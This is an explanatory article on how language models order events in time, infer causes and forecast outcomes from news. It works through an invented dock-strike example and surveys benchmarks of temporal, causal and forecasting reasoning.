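# Temporal and causal reasoning about events in language models: anticipating an outcome the text does not state

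## What changes when the answer is not in the text

Temporal and causal reasoning about events means working out from text when events happened, which ones caused others, and what is likely to happen next. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to do some of this when users ask about the news. A model can often answer a question about the past by finding a text that records what happened, but no such text exists yet for a question about next month.

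An event, in this field, is something that happens or changes at a time, such as a vote, a strike or a resignation. Pustejovsky, Castaño and colleagues, in *TimeML*, a standard for marking events and dates in text, include both momentary events and events that last. They also warn that news articles mention events that never took place. One of their sample questions is whether the energy company Enron merged with its rival Dynegy, a merger that newspapers wrote about but that never happened. Similarly, an article can mention a feared shortage or a planned walkout that has not happened.

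A forecasting question asks about an outcome that is still undecided on the question date, the day the question is asked. The answer may use only text published before that date. Resolution comes later, when the outcome becomes known and someone can score the forecast.

### An invented dock strike

Suppose that it is 11 March 2026 and a user asks a model, "Will the dock strike end by 31 March?" The strike is an invented one, and so are the four news reports that the model has to work with:

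| Date of report | Content |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2024 | A vote by dockworkers to reject a mediator's offer, in an earlier strike |
| 2 March 2026 | A walkout by workers on Sunday, after a cut in overtime pay in February |
| 9 March 2026 | The naming of a mediator on Friday |
| 10 March 2026 | A supermarket chain's warning that it expects shortages if the port stays closed past the 20th |

The question date is 11 March, so the model may use the report of 10 March but not a report of 12 March. If the strike ends on 24 March, the question resolves to yes that day. It can resolve to no only after 31 March has passed with the strike still running.

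### Four questions about the same strike

The question "In which month did the cut in overtime pay come?" asks for a stated fact, since the report of 2 March gives the answer, February. *PIRLS 2026 Reading Assessment Framework*, by Sabatini, Kennedy and colleagues, is the plan for an international reading test taken by children in their fourth year of school. It counts a question as this kind if the question and its answer use the text's own words, or close synonyms, and those words are within a sentence or two of each other. Such questions make up about a fifth of the test.

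No report gives the order of the walkout and the naming of the mediator, but the reports of 2 and 9 March together establish that the walkout came first. A reader who works this out has inferred an unstated fact. Inference in the children's test can go well beyond the literal words, to a character's motives or the cause of an event, but Sabatini and colleagues accept an interpretation only if the reader can derive it from the text, not if it rests on personal experience alone.

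Answering "Why did the workers walk out?" means reasoning back from a known outcome to a likely cause, here the cut in overtime pay. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) consists of 2,831 questions of this kind, each with a set of news documents and four candidate causes. In one question, the known outcome is that videos of an assassination circulated on social media. The right answer is that a man fired twice at Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister. The wrong answers are also connected with the story: the gun was handmade, security arrested a suspect, and Abe had held a government post in the early 2000s.

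People agree less about what caused an event than about facts the text states. When three people independently judged whether one event had directly caused another, their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The events had already happened, though, so a fuller record could have helped them decide.

"Will the dock strike end by 31 March?" is a forecasting question. A reader who understands all four reports and draws every inference correctly still will not know the answer, because on 11 March no document contains it. Two careful readers might put the chance at 40% and 55%, even if neither has misread anything.

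### The task stated formally

Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *FORECASTQA*, a dataset of forecasting questions drawn from news articles, give the task a compact form. It has a question Q, a question date t_Q, a set C of possible answers, and a collection of articles. Write t_A for the date of any article that the model may use, and t_S for the date of the article that settles the question. The rule is then

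t_A < t_Q ≤ t_S

and the model has to choose from C. In the dock-strike example, t_Q is 11 March 2026, C contains "yes" and "no", and the four reports are the usable articles. The settling article can appear on 11 March at the earliest. (Jin and colleagues define t_Q slightly differently, as the last date on which Q is still a forecasting question, and imagine someone asking it the day before. The same articles get through either way.)

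The question is a forecast only because of those dates. If t_Q were 2 April and the verb were in the past tense, the question would be about a stated fact, and a reader could find the answer in any newspaper from the day before. Ordinary factual questions can also depend on a date. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) checked by hand 150 answers that an automatic scorer had marked wrong. Seventeen were answers to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when they were asked or which article they referred to, such as what the latest version of Microsoft Office 2010 was.

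A question writer therefore has to be strict about time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) sets rules for turning news articles into forecasting questions. Each question must look forward, include any dates it needs, such as a month by which something will happen, and not mention the source article. It must not ask about facts that people already knew before the article came out. The dock-strike question passes, mainly because it includes the words "by 31 March". Without a deadline, the answer would almost certainly be yes, since nearly every strike ends eventually.

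The set C can contain more answers than yes and no. "When will the strike end?" has a possible answer for each day ahead. For questions about dates and quantities, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests asking the model for a series of points, from the 5th percentile to the 95th in steps of five. The first point would be the date by which the model gives the strike a 5% chance of ending, the second the date for 10%, and so on.

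*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the task to events that are already over. Each question has a simulated forecast date, which serves as t_Q, and a separate resolution date. The model receives only evidence from before the simulated date and gives a probability along with its answer. Because the outcome is already known, a tester can score the forecast immediately instead of waiting weeks for the event to resolve.

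### What the model has to go on

Roberts and colleagues distinguish three ways of asking a model a question. In reading comprehension, the model gets a passage that contains the answer. In the second, which they compare to an open-book exam, the model can search a collection of documents but isn't told where the answer is. In closed-book answering, the model gets only the question and has to rely on what it learned in training. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, their smallest model, with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), got 29.1% right closed-book, and a model fifty times the size got 50.1%.

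Retrieval means searching a collection for documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model. This can greatly improve accuracy on factual questions. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every model in a family of small models became much more accurate when given a passage containing the answer. The passage that originally came with the question helped more than one from the models' own training data. *NanoKnow* compares the original passage to an answer booklet and the training-data passage to a textbook. No document contains the answer to a forecasting question on the question date, so for the dock strike, retrieval can at best find the four reports.

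Forecasting also makes search harder. A tester who asks the question in December as if it were still 11 March needs a search that returns nothing from after 10 March. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* lists this as one of the field's significant practical difficulties. Closed-book forecasting avoids the search. Without reports, a model can still use what its training data contained about strikes in general, but it has no information about this strike's mediator.

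The latest events a model can recall depend on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Developers generally publish this date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues against treating it as a guarantee, because developers provide it to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not with forecasting tests in mind.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures models' cutoff dates independently. It asks a range of models 200 closed-book multiple-choice questions about each month's financial facts and looks for the month in which accuracy falls to its lower level. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy did not reach the lower level until June 2026. The June estimate is somewhat uncertain, since resampling the questions sometimes moved it back as far as March.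 For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the official cutoff is 30 April and the measured month is again June, which resampling barely changed.

So a real question dated 11 March 2026 falls within the period covered by Astra's training data by either measure, and may fall within Sol's, however carefully a tester has dated the articles. Chi and colleagues argue that if a model's training text runs to 2025, its answer about an election from 2022 comes from memory and doesn't count as a forecast. Leakage is the general name for later information reaching the model through training or search. An invented strike avoids leakage because it has no outcome for a model to have read about, but that also means nobody can score a forecast of it, so forecasting tests have to use real events.

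### Four steps, each resting on the one before

To justify its answer to the dock-strike question, a model has to put the events in order, work out which caused which, project them forward to the deadline, and estimate how likely each answer is. A model can also produce a probability without taking these steps, and that probability may still turn out well.

A cause must occur before its effect, so the order of events has to be established before their causes. Cao and colleagues built their test in that order. They arranged the events of each news topic on a timeline and then, for each event to be explained, took only earlier events as candidate causes. An earlier event is not necessarily a cause, so the timeline can only narrow the candidates.

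Sometimes a reader can also infer temporal order from a causal relation. A reader who learns that a pay cut caused a walkout also learns that the cut came first, even if the article mentions the walkout first. In *Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations*, Ning, Feng and colleagues (2019) observe that one relation often determines the other. Their program inferred both relations together, under the constraint that causes precede effects, and this improved its extraction of both.

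Predicting what happens next depends on knowing what caused the earlier events, since a list of dates alone gives no reason to expect any particular outcome. If the cut in overtime pay started the strike, an offer on overtime pay could end it, and a mediator might help bring about such an offer. If the workers walked out for another reason, the port might stay shut even after a deal on overtime. To estimate the probability that the strike ends by 31 March, a model needs some account of how it could end by then and how it could continue.

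Some forecasting systems follow much the same steps explicitly. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns dated articles into a graph whose links stand for causing, enabling or preventing. The system leaves out evidence known to date from the forecast's cutoff or later. It then follows chains of links forward and keeps only those that end at the outcome in question. It tallies chains that favour the outcome separately from chains that count against it. Where two chains on the same side share most of their links, it drops the weaker one to avoid counting the same evidence twice. It combines the two tallies into a probability, which it blends with a direct estimate from the language model. If no chain reaches the outcome, it uses the direct estimate alone.

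A mistake at the start can affect every later step. Suppose a model assigns the rejected offer to the present strike instead of the 2024 strike. It would then conclude that the dockworkers have already turned down a mediator, and treat their refusal as a reason for the strike to continue. The mediator named in March would look like a second attempt after a failure, making a long strike seem likely. Each step after the first is sensible, but together they lead the model to give a low probability that the strike will end by 31 March.

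## Putting events in order

A model avoids that mistake if it places the 2024 vote correctly in time. This requires building a timeline from the reports by finding the events, dating them, merging repeated accounts of the same event, and marking any that have not happened yet.

### From dated reports to a timeline

Models make errors even at the first step, finding the events. For *From Single- to Cross-Document*, a test of how well models analyse events, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mark the events in some documents and then checked the results by hand. The model's typical errors included marking plans, predictions, and things the text denied or mentioned only as a condition as if they had happened. Under the paper's rules, the word "not" doesn't create an event, but "reject" does, because rejecting something is an act.

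In the dock-strike reports, the supermarket chain's warning is therefore an event, but the shortages are not. The 2024 vote is an event even though the deal the workers turned down never came about.

The next step is to date the events. In the report of 2 March, the workers walked out "on Sunday", and in the report of 9 March, a mediator was named "on Friday". Both reports came out on a Monday, so the walkout was on 1 March and the mediator was named on 6 March. A model that took "Friday" to mean the coming one would date the naming to 13 March, two days after the question date. A news report's publication date fixes the week. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) points out that without such a date, a reader can't tell whether "on Tuesday" came before "that Friday".

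But the publication date can't be used in place of the date of the event. The same report mentions both the overtime cut and the walkout, so a model that used publication dates would put both on 2 March and lose the fact that the cut came first.

*NTS-CoT* (2026), a method for summarising news as a timeline, prompts a model to pick the most significant event in each article and give its year, month and day. For the dock strike, the model would pick the walkout but probably not the overtime cut, which the report mentions only in passing. The report dates the cut only to "February", so a model that had to give a full date would need to invent the day.

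Resolving such phrases can be hard when the text is long. *TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,522 questions about time, drawn from the database Wikidata, news articles and long conversations. The conversations include phrases like "Last Saturday", whose meaning depends on the day they were spoken. On questions about finding times and dating events in these conversations, the smaller open models scored at most about 41 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons at length before answering, scored 65 on finding times but only 49 on dating events.

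Several reports may also cover the same event. If the 9 March report mentions the walkout again, a model has to recognise it as the walkout of 1 March and not count a second one. Wen and colleagues' system looks for pairs of mentions that are similar in meaning, share participants, and come from documents dated within a month of each other. Language models then judge whether the two mentions refer to the same event. If so, the system applies the relations it has found for one mention to the other.

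The one-month limit keeps a program from treating the 2024 vote and the 2026 naming as parts of one mediation. Both involve dockworkers and a mediator, and little except the 22 months between the reports distinguishes them.

The finished timeline looks like this:

| Date of event | Event | Date of report | Status on 11 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2024 or shortly before | Vote to reject a mediator's offer | 12 May 2024 | Happened, in an earlier strike |
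| February 2026, day unknown | Cut in overtime pay | 2 March 2026 | Happened |
| 1 March 2026 | Walkout, which begins the strike | 2 March 2026 | Happened; strike still running |
| 6 March 2026 | Naming of a mediator | 9 March 2026 | Happened |
| 10 March 2026 or shortly before | Supermarket chain's warning | 10 March 2026 | Happened |
| After 20 March 2026 | Shortages | 10 March 2026 | Expected, if the port stays closed |

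If a model ignored the date of the 2024 report, the vote would make just as much sense after the new mediator was named, as the workers' response to the appointment.

Sorting the material before a model reads it may help. *Test of Time* (2024) gave models sets of independent facts, whose order should not have affected the answers. The models did worst when the facts were shuffled and best when they were sorted by subject and starting date.

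### Thirteen ways for two events to stand in time

"Before" and "after" do not cover every pair on this timeline, because a strike lasts. The naming of the mediator came while the strike was going on. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen published a complete set of relations for events that have a start and an end. Write X_s and X_e for the start and end of event X, with X_s earlier than X_e, and likewise for Y:

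| X to Y | Y to X | Condition | Example of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | after | X_e < Y_s | The overtime cut, and the strike |
| meets | met by | X_e = Y_s | The last shift before the strike, and the strike |
| overlaps | overlapped by | X_s < Y_s < X_e < Y_e | The strike, and talks that begin during it and outlast it |
| starts | started by | X_s = Y_s, X_e < Y_e | The first day of the strike, and the strike |
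| during | contains | Y_s < X_s, X_e < Y_e | The naming of the mediator, and the strike |
| finishes | finished by | X_e = Y_e, Y_s < X_s | The last day of the strike, and the strike |
| equals | equals | X_s = Y_s, X_e = Y_e | The strike, and a port closure that begins and ends with it |

Six of the rows give two relations each and the last gives one, which makes thirteen relations. Exactly one of these relations holds between any two events.

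Composition means working out an unstated relation from two known ones. Let A be the overtime cut, B the walkout and C the naming of the mediator. If A is before B, then A_e < B_s. If B is before C, then B_e < C_s. Since B starts before it ends, the whole chain is

A_e < B_s < B_e < C_s

and so A is before C. No report compares the overtime cut with the naming of the mediator, but a model can get their order this way.

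Two relations often only narrow the possibilities. Of the 169 ways to combine two of Allen's relations, Sakhawat and colleagues count 97 that leave a single answer. In the strike example, the strike contains the naming of the mediator, and the naming is before the deadline, 31 March, treated here as an event that lasts a day. Five relations between the strike and 31 March remain possible: the strike may end before that day begins, just as it begins, during it, just as it ends, or after it. The forecasting question resolves to no in the last case and to yes in the other four, so the order of the known events does not settle the answer.

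Two checks can catch errors in a set of relations without an answer key. Converse consistency requires that the two directions of a pair agree. If a model puts the walkout before the naming, it must also put the naming after the walkout. Satisfiability requires that the events can be arranged on one timeline so that all the relations are true. Suppose a model puts the cut before the walkout, the walkout before the naming, and the naming before the cut. Each pair may agree in both directions, but together the three relations would require the cut to come before itself. A program can test satisfiability by turning every relation into comparisons of start and end times and looking for a loop like this one.

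Neither check would catch a model that put the 2024 vote in March 2026, because the cut, the walkout, the naming and the vote would still form a consistent timeline.

### Models given the relations

Models are fairly good at composition. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, tested this with 1,200 puzzles about lettered events. Given "A after C, B during C", for example, a model might have to decide whether A is after B. It is, because B ended before C did and A began only after C had ended. The easiest puzzles had three events, and the hardest had sixteen events and about sixty stated relations.

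The models had to write out their steps, and a program checked each step against everything that follows from the stated facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right answer with no wrong steps 83% of the time, and 75.5% on the hardest puzzles. The figures for GPT-5-mini were 79.8% and 72.5%. Two mid-sized open models reached the right answer through at least one wrong step in more than a quarter of cases. This is easy to do when the answer is yes or no.

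In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) asked 32 models for converses and compositions in nine systems of relations, including Allen's. Every model did better than guessing, but none was consistently right. The easiest system treats events as single points in time, so it needs only three relations.

### Models given the text

Sakhawat and colleagues set a harder task, in which the models had to find the relations themselves. They wrote 360 short English narratives, most of them personal stories set in Bangladesh, and labelled every pair of chosen events with one of Allen's relations. A typical narrative had 241 words and 17 events. Only 22 narratives mentioned a year or a day of the month, so readers had to rely on tense and on phrases such as "twelve days later". Given a narrative and a list of its events, the model had to write out a grid showing the relation of every event to every other.

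About 61% of the pairs were "before", because the list usually followed the order of events. A rule that always answers "before" therefore gets about 61% right without using the text, so the main measure was macro-F1. The F1 score for a relation combines the share of its cases that the model found with how often the model was right when it used that label. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all thirteen relations, with rare ones counting as much as common ones. The "always before" rule has a macro-F1 of only 0.058.

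| | Macro-F1, all pairs | Accuracy, all pairs | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy, answered pairs | "Always before" on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 45.2% | 60.0% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 35.0% | 48.1% | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 32.8% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 20.2% | 34.5% | 58.5% | 62.4% |
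| Always before | 0.058 | 60.7% | 100% | | |

A fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost nothing usable. The other four beat the rule on macro-F1, but none matched its accuracy over all pairs.

Much of that shortfall comes from formatting. When a row of the grid had one symbol too many or too few, the scoring program discarded the whole row. More than three quarters of the DeepSeek model's bad rows were off by exactly one symbol. Sakhawat and colleagues then wrote a less strict program that kept the symbols it could still place with certainty and filled some gaps from the model's answer for the same pair in the other direction. This recovered about three fifths of the DeepSeek model's missing pairs and three quarters of GPT-6-Luna's. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose to about 63%, level with "always before", and its macro-F1 rose to 0.301.

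The DeepSeek model and GPT-6-Luna were much more accurate than the rule on the pairs they answered. Those pairs came disproportionately from short narratives, which makes the models look better than they are. But short narratives are also closer in length to the dock strike timeline, which has six entries. On narratives with 8 to 15 events, the DeepSeek model answered nearly every pair and got 82% of its answers right.

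The models almost never recognised overlaps. No model's F1 score was above 0.07 for either of the two overlap relations, though these made up only 2.5% of pairs. The DeepSeek model also did worse on flashbacks. Its accuracy on before-and-after pairs was 74% when both the narrative and the event list put the later event first, and about 91% otherwise. News reports also often give the latest development first and the background after it. The report of 2 March describes the walkout first and then the earlier overtime cut.

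A consistent timeline could still be wrong. The DeepSeek model broke converse consistency in only 0.3% of the pairs it answered in both directions, and 88% of its complete timelines were satisfiable, but it was wrong on a quarter of the pairs it answered. Sakhawat and colleagues also had a program change each timeline as little as possible until it was satisfiable. On the pairs the models had answered, this changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose only because the program filled in blanks, and filling every blank with "before" raised it more.

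They conclude that models struggle mainly with reading the relations out of the text. On pairs of events at least two sentences apart, at most 4.4% of any model's errors were cases where it got two relations right but missed the third one that follows from them. Such cases would be common if the problem were composition. The scores on Zhou and colleagues' puzzles, which require no reading, also support this conclusion, although the two studies tested different models.

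These results are limited evidence about the best models, because the five in the study are mostly small and cheap. The entire experiment cost about $9. There is also no human score to compare them with. For 32 narratives, the relations in the answer key could not all be true together, because the annotators had assumed that if A meets B and B meets C, then A meets C. In fact A is before C, with B in between. The ranking of the models stayed the same without those narratives.

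### Older tests and stronger models

*TIMEBENCH* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined ten earlier datasets, with questions ranging from date arithmetic to the order of events that a text only implies. GPT-4 averaged 73.7 and people 91.5. The gap was smallest on common-sense questions, such as how often two people are likely to talk, and largest on relating events to times and to each other, where GPT-4 scored 66.5 and people 89.0.

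Wei and colleagues' news questions are closer to the dock strike, because the evidence is spread over several articles. Each model received three articles picked by a search program. No model put three events in the right order on more than 30% of the questions, compared with one in six for random guessing. The best-known models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, answered only about thirty of these questions, so their exact scores are unreliable. The search may also have caused some of the failures, since GPT-4o's score dropped from 24% to 14% with a different search method.

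Qian and colleagues' TNR benchmark (2026) combines questions about amounts of time with questions about order. Sakhawat and colleagues cite it as evidence that models use shortcuts instead of working out the answer.

Models that reason at length before answering do much better at sorting events, at least when they can already date the events. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), several models did no better than chance at identifying which of two events came first, and others did poorly even though they could date events. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) made sure a model could give the year of every event before asking it to sort them. GPT-4.1 correctly ordered five twentieth-century events 45% of the time and ten events 10% of the time, but never correctly ordered twenty.

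They then gave shuffled lists of US presidents to models that can reason before answering. GPT-5 at medium or high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted every list perfectly, up to all 43 names. With little or no reasoning, the same models failed on long lists much as GPT-4.1 did. In one example, Claude wrote down the presidents' terms in office in its reasoning, then sorted by them. A model could handle the dock strike the same way, by dating each event before comparing any two. It would have to infer those dates from phrases like "on Friday", though, whereas the presidents' dates were already in its memory.

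None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the low scores on reading may already be out of date.

### What a forecast needs besides the order

A forecast depends on when the question is asked, whereas the order of two past events does not. Suppose that a user asks about the dock strike on 25 March instead of 11 March, and the model still has only the four reports. On 11 March, the newest report is a day old, and the chain's warning about the port staying closed implies that it was still closed on the 10th. By 25 March, that report is fifteen days old and the 20th has passed, so the shortages have either begun or not. The strike may also be over, so a model that still described the port as closed would be relying on outdated evidence.

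A model has to check whether later events have changed the situation each report describes, because age alone does not make a report stale. The overtime cut happened in February, and it still matters on 11 March as long as the employers have not reversed it. If they restored the pay on 10 March, the 2 March report would still be accurate about February but would mislead anyone who used it to describe the dispute now.

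The 2024 vote is stale as evidence about the present talks, since the workers have not yet voted on anything this time. It is still useful as a past case because it shows that these dockworkers have turned down a mediator before. A recent article can also contain old news. If a newspaper mentioned the 2024 vote as background on 10 March, the vote would still be almost two years old.

A forecast also depends on how much time is left. On 11 March there are 20 days until the deadline, and on 25 March there are six, which gives a new mediator far less time to bring about a deal. Allen's relations don't include lengths of time. The overtime cut and the 2024 vote are both "before" the walkout, although the cut came weeks earlier at most and the vote almost two years earlier. Wei and colleagues ask how long passed between two dates in a text, but a forecaster has to measure from the question date,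 which appears in none of the reports, and then judge what could happen in the days that remain.

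## Telling causes from events that merely came first

A timeline doesn't show which events caused which. In the report of 2 March, the dockworkers walked out "after a cut in overtime pay". Literally, "after" gives only the order. Most readers will infer that the workers walked out because of the cut, and they are probably right, since workers often strike over pay and a reporter has little reason to mention an unrelated pay cut. If the report had instead said "after a week of heavy rain", few readers would think the rain caused the walkout.

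Causes come before their effects, so the naming of the mediator on 6 March can't have caused the walkout on 1 March. The shortages can't have caused it either, because they haven't happened. But the supermarket chain's warning about them could cause later events, for example by pushing the employers to settle.

Models sometimes blame a problem on an event that happened after it began. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, lists this as a type of error. In its example, a program began saving data in the background at 12:20, and the model blamed the save for memory problems that had started at 12:15. Software can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the two times, but that check doesn't work for the post hoc fallacy (from the Latin for "after this, therefore because of this"). There, a model treats an event as a cause just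 because it came first, so the times are in the right order.

### Kinds of cause

A direct cause triggers its effect. In their test of causal questions, Cao and colleagues give the example of a flood, counting prolonged heavy rain as the direct cause and global warming as background, even though warming may be relevant too. Earlier events can also stand in other relations to later ones:

| Relation | Example from the dock strike | Consequence for a forecast |
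|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The overtime cut triggers the walkout | Restoring the pay could end the strike |
| Precondition, which makes an effect possible | The chain gets its goods through this port, so a closure can empty its shelves | Using another port could prevent the shortages |
| Background factor, which makes an effect likelier | The 2024 dispute leaves the workers distrustful of their employers | The distrust may slow down a deal, but it doesn't explain why the walkout came in March 2026 |
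| Shared cause, which produces two effects | The walkout leads to both the naming of the mediator and the chain's warning | Dismissing the mediator would not make the shortages any less likely |

Order misleads most easily in the last row. The mediator was named four days before the chain's warning, so a model that mistakes order for cause would conclude that the naming led to the warning.

One test for a cause is whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. If nobody had named a mediator, the port would still have been closed and the chain would still have had reason to warn its customers, so naming the mediator probably didn't cause the warning. The test is less useful for separating direct causes from preconditions, because both can pass it. Without the overtime cut there might have been no walkout, and without the port as a supply route there would be no shortages.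 The difference is that the pay changed shortly before the walkout, whereas the chain had presumably used the port for years.

### How strongly one event caused another

People often see causes as a matter of degree. To build *CRAB*, a dataset of news events, Romanou, Montariol and colleagues (2023) collected 173 articles about 20 major stories, such as Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. They arranged each story's events on a timeline and asked seven crowd workers to rate each of 2,730 pairs of events from 0 (no causal link) to 100. Only 12% of pairs scored below 20 and 27% scored above 80, while about three in five fell in between.

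The crowd workers' agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Three experts then reviewed the most doubtful quarter of the pairs. Their agreement was 0.70, but their task was easier because they saw the average score and only had to choose between neighbouring categories.

New information can also change a rating. Suppose we learned from a fifth report that the port's employers had announced layoffs two days before the walkout. The overtime cut would still have come before the walkout, but it would look like a weaker cause.

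GPT-4, the best model on most of the study's tasks, tended to rate links as stronger than people did. It often rated a pair as moderately linked when people saw no link. It also did better when both events came from the same article. Reporters tend to spell out causes within an article, but there may be no written account of a link between events in different articles. The dock-strike reports pose the same problem, since none of them connects the walkout with the naming of the mediator.

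### Models that learned only the order

A model that names the overtime cut as the cause of the walkout may just be relying on the many strikes over pay in its training data. To rule this out, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, made up 100 events with names like "event4" and drew a hidden causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 36,000 short texts about these events. In one version, the texts gave only the order of events, in sentences such as "event4 preceded event9". Afterwards they checked whether the model gave the highest probability to the statement that event4 caused event9, that event9 caused event4, or that neither caused the other.

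The smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, at first learned to identify causes by word order rather than by time. When the training sentences always mentioned the earlier event first, the model chose that event as the cause 93% of the time if the test statement used the same order ("event4 causes event9"), but only 2% of the time if the statement reversed it ("event9 is caused by event4"). When the training sentences always mentioned the later event first ("event9 followed event4"), the figures were 0% and 100%. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters also relied on word order. Reversing the order in as few as a tenth of the training sentences reduced the problem.

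Once the word order was random, models of all three sizes committed the post hoc fallacy. They inferred "X caused Y" from "X came before Y" more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, and the larger models did so more often than the smaller ones. The models also tended, correctly, to reject a later event as the cause of an earlier one. The smallest model did so in 77% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

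The pairs in this test were causes and effects in the hidden graph, so the models' answers happened to be true. Joshi and colleagues still count them as errors because the training sentences gave no grounds for them.

As a remedy, they added sentences stating whether one event caused another, but only for some of the pairs. For pairs without such a sentence, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X caused Y", even though these pairs were also causes and effects in the hidden graph. The model had become less likely to infer a cause, but it hadn't learned to tell causes from coincidences, and nothing in its training text would have allowed it to.

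The models did badly even when the text gave grounds for a causal conclusion. After training on sentences of the form "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", the smallest model identified X as the cause 29% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and the larger models did no better than guessing.

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and learned about the events through training. A model answering the dock-strike question would be given the reports, so the word-order shortcut may matter less. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) asked models both "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?" about pairs of events and found their answers reasonably consistent.

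### Stories told backwards

Models can also make mistakes about events described in a prompt. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024, revised 2025), Yamin, Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 short stories. Each story described a chain of events and explicitly stated every causal link. Human readers recovered the right chain from 98 of 100 sampled stories.

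In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The forward version presents the events in that order. The reverse version starts with the fundraiser, followed by the wine tasting that made it possible, and then the exhibition. GPT-4o answered questions about the forward stories very well. Its accuracy was lower on the reverse stories and fell further as the chains got longer, because it often assumed that the event mentioned first was the cause. Neither asking it to reason step by step nor showing it worked examples helped noticeably.

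The report of 2 March mentions the walkout before the overtime cut, so a model with this habit could conclude that the walkout caused the cut. The mistake would look plausible because employers sometimes cut pay to punish strikers.

Yamin and colleagues also tested stories that contradicted what the models already believed. In one, a stressful job costs a woman sleep, and the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful. According to the story, the job did lead to greater happiness, but a model that relies on its general knowledge will say no. For a more realistic version, they joined up sentences from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims taken from web pages. These were the accuracies:

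| Method | Story fits the model's beliefs | Story conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Using only the model's causal graph | 97.9% | 93.2% |

For the last row, the model first wrote out a causal graph of the whole story, and the answer then came from the graph alone. This method was as accurate on the reverse stories as on the forward ones. But when GPT-4o received both its own graph and a reverse story, the improvement disappeared. Yamin and colleagues suspect that drawing the whole graph forces a model to follow the whole story, while a question about two events lets it use the shortcut if it can read the story.

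A model's general knowledge usually helps, and only about 5% of the relations in CauseNet conflicted with it. But it would hinder the model in an unusual dispute. If the dockworkers had walked out over a pay rise because only new recruits were getting it, a model might ignore the report and look for a pay cut.

### Finding the direct cause in noisy news

The stories in these experiments are short and contain little besides the chain of events. *SemEval-2026 Task 12*, the competition that Cao and colleagues ran, is closer to a real news search. Its questions cover 60 news topics from 2016 to 2025, with about 20 documents per topic. The organisers added articles on similar subjects that had nothing to do with the cause.

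They define the task formally as well. Let O be the known event, K the background knowledge and h a possible cause. A system has to find the simplest and most direct h for which

K ∪ {h} ⊨ O

which means that O follows from K and h together. For the walkout, K might include the fact that dockworkers depend on overtime, and h would be the cut. The formula is stricter than real events allow, because a pay cut doesn't guarantee a strike. In practice, three people judged whether each candidate was a strong direct cause, a moderate one or none. Their agreement was 0.51, and the organisers threw out any pair on which all three disagreed.

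More than one of the four options can be right. Some wrong options are events that happened after the one to be explained. Others share names or keywords with it but did not cause it, and still others are background conditions or indirect causes. If the walkout were the event to be explained, the naming of the mediator and the 2024 vote would both make good wrong options. Some questions include the option that none of the others is correct. A system scores 1 for choosing exactly the right set, 0.5 for choosing only part of it with no wrong options, and 0 if it chooses any wrong option.

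In a pilot on 200 questions, GPT-4 scored 68.7 out of 100 with the full documents and 70.4 with a timeline summary. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, improved more, from 53.7 to 60.7. So part of the difficulty is finding the relevant passages, but even with the summary both models scored well below 100.

The winning team scored 0.95, and the next two scored 0.91 and 0.90. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. It first drops documents that look unrelated to the rest. A language model then writes an assessment of each option before choosing, and the system can repeat this three times and take a majority vote. Finally, eight fixed rules correct the answers. One rule gives identical options the same verdict, and others compare answers across questions on the same topic.

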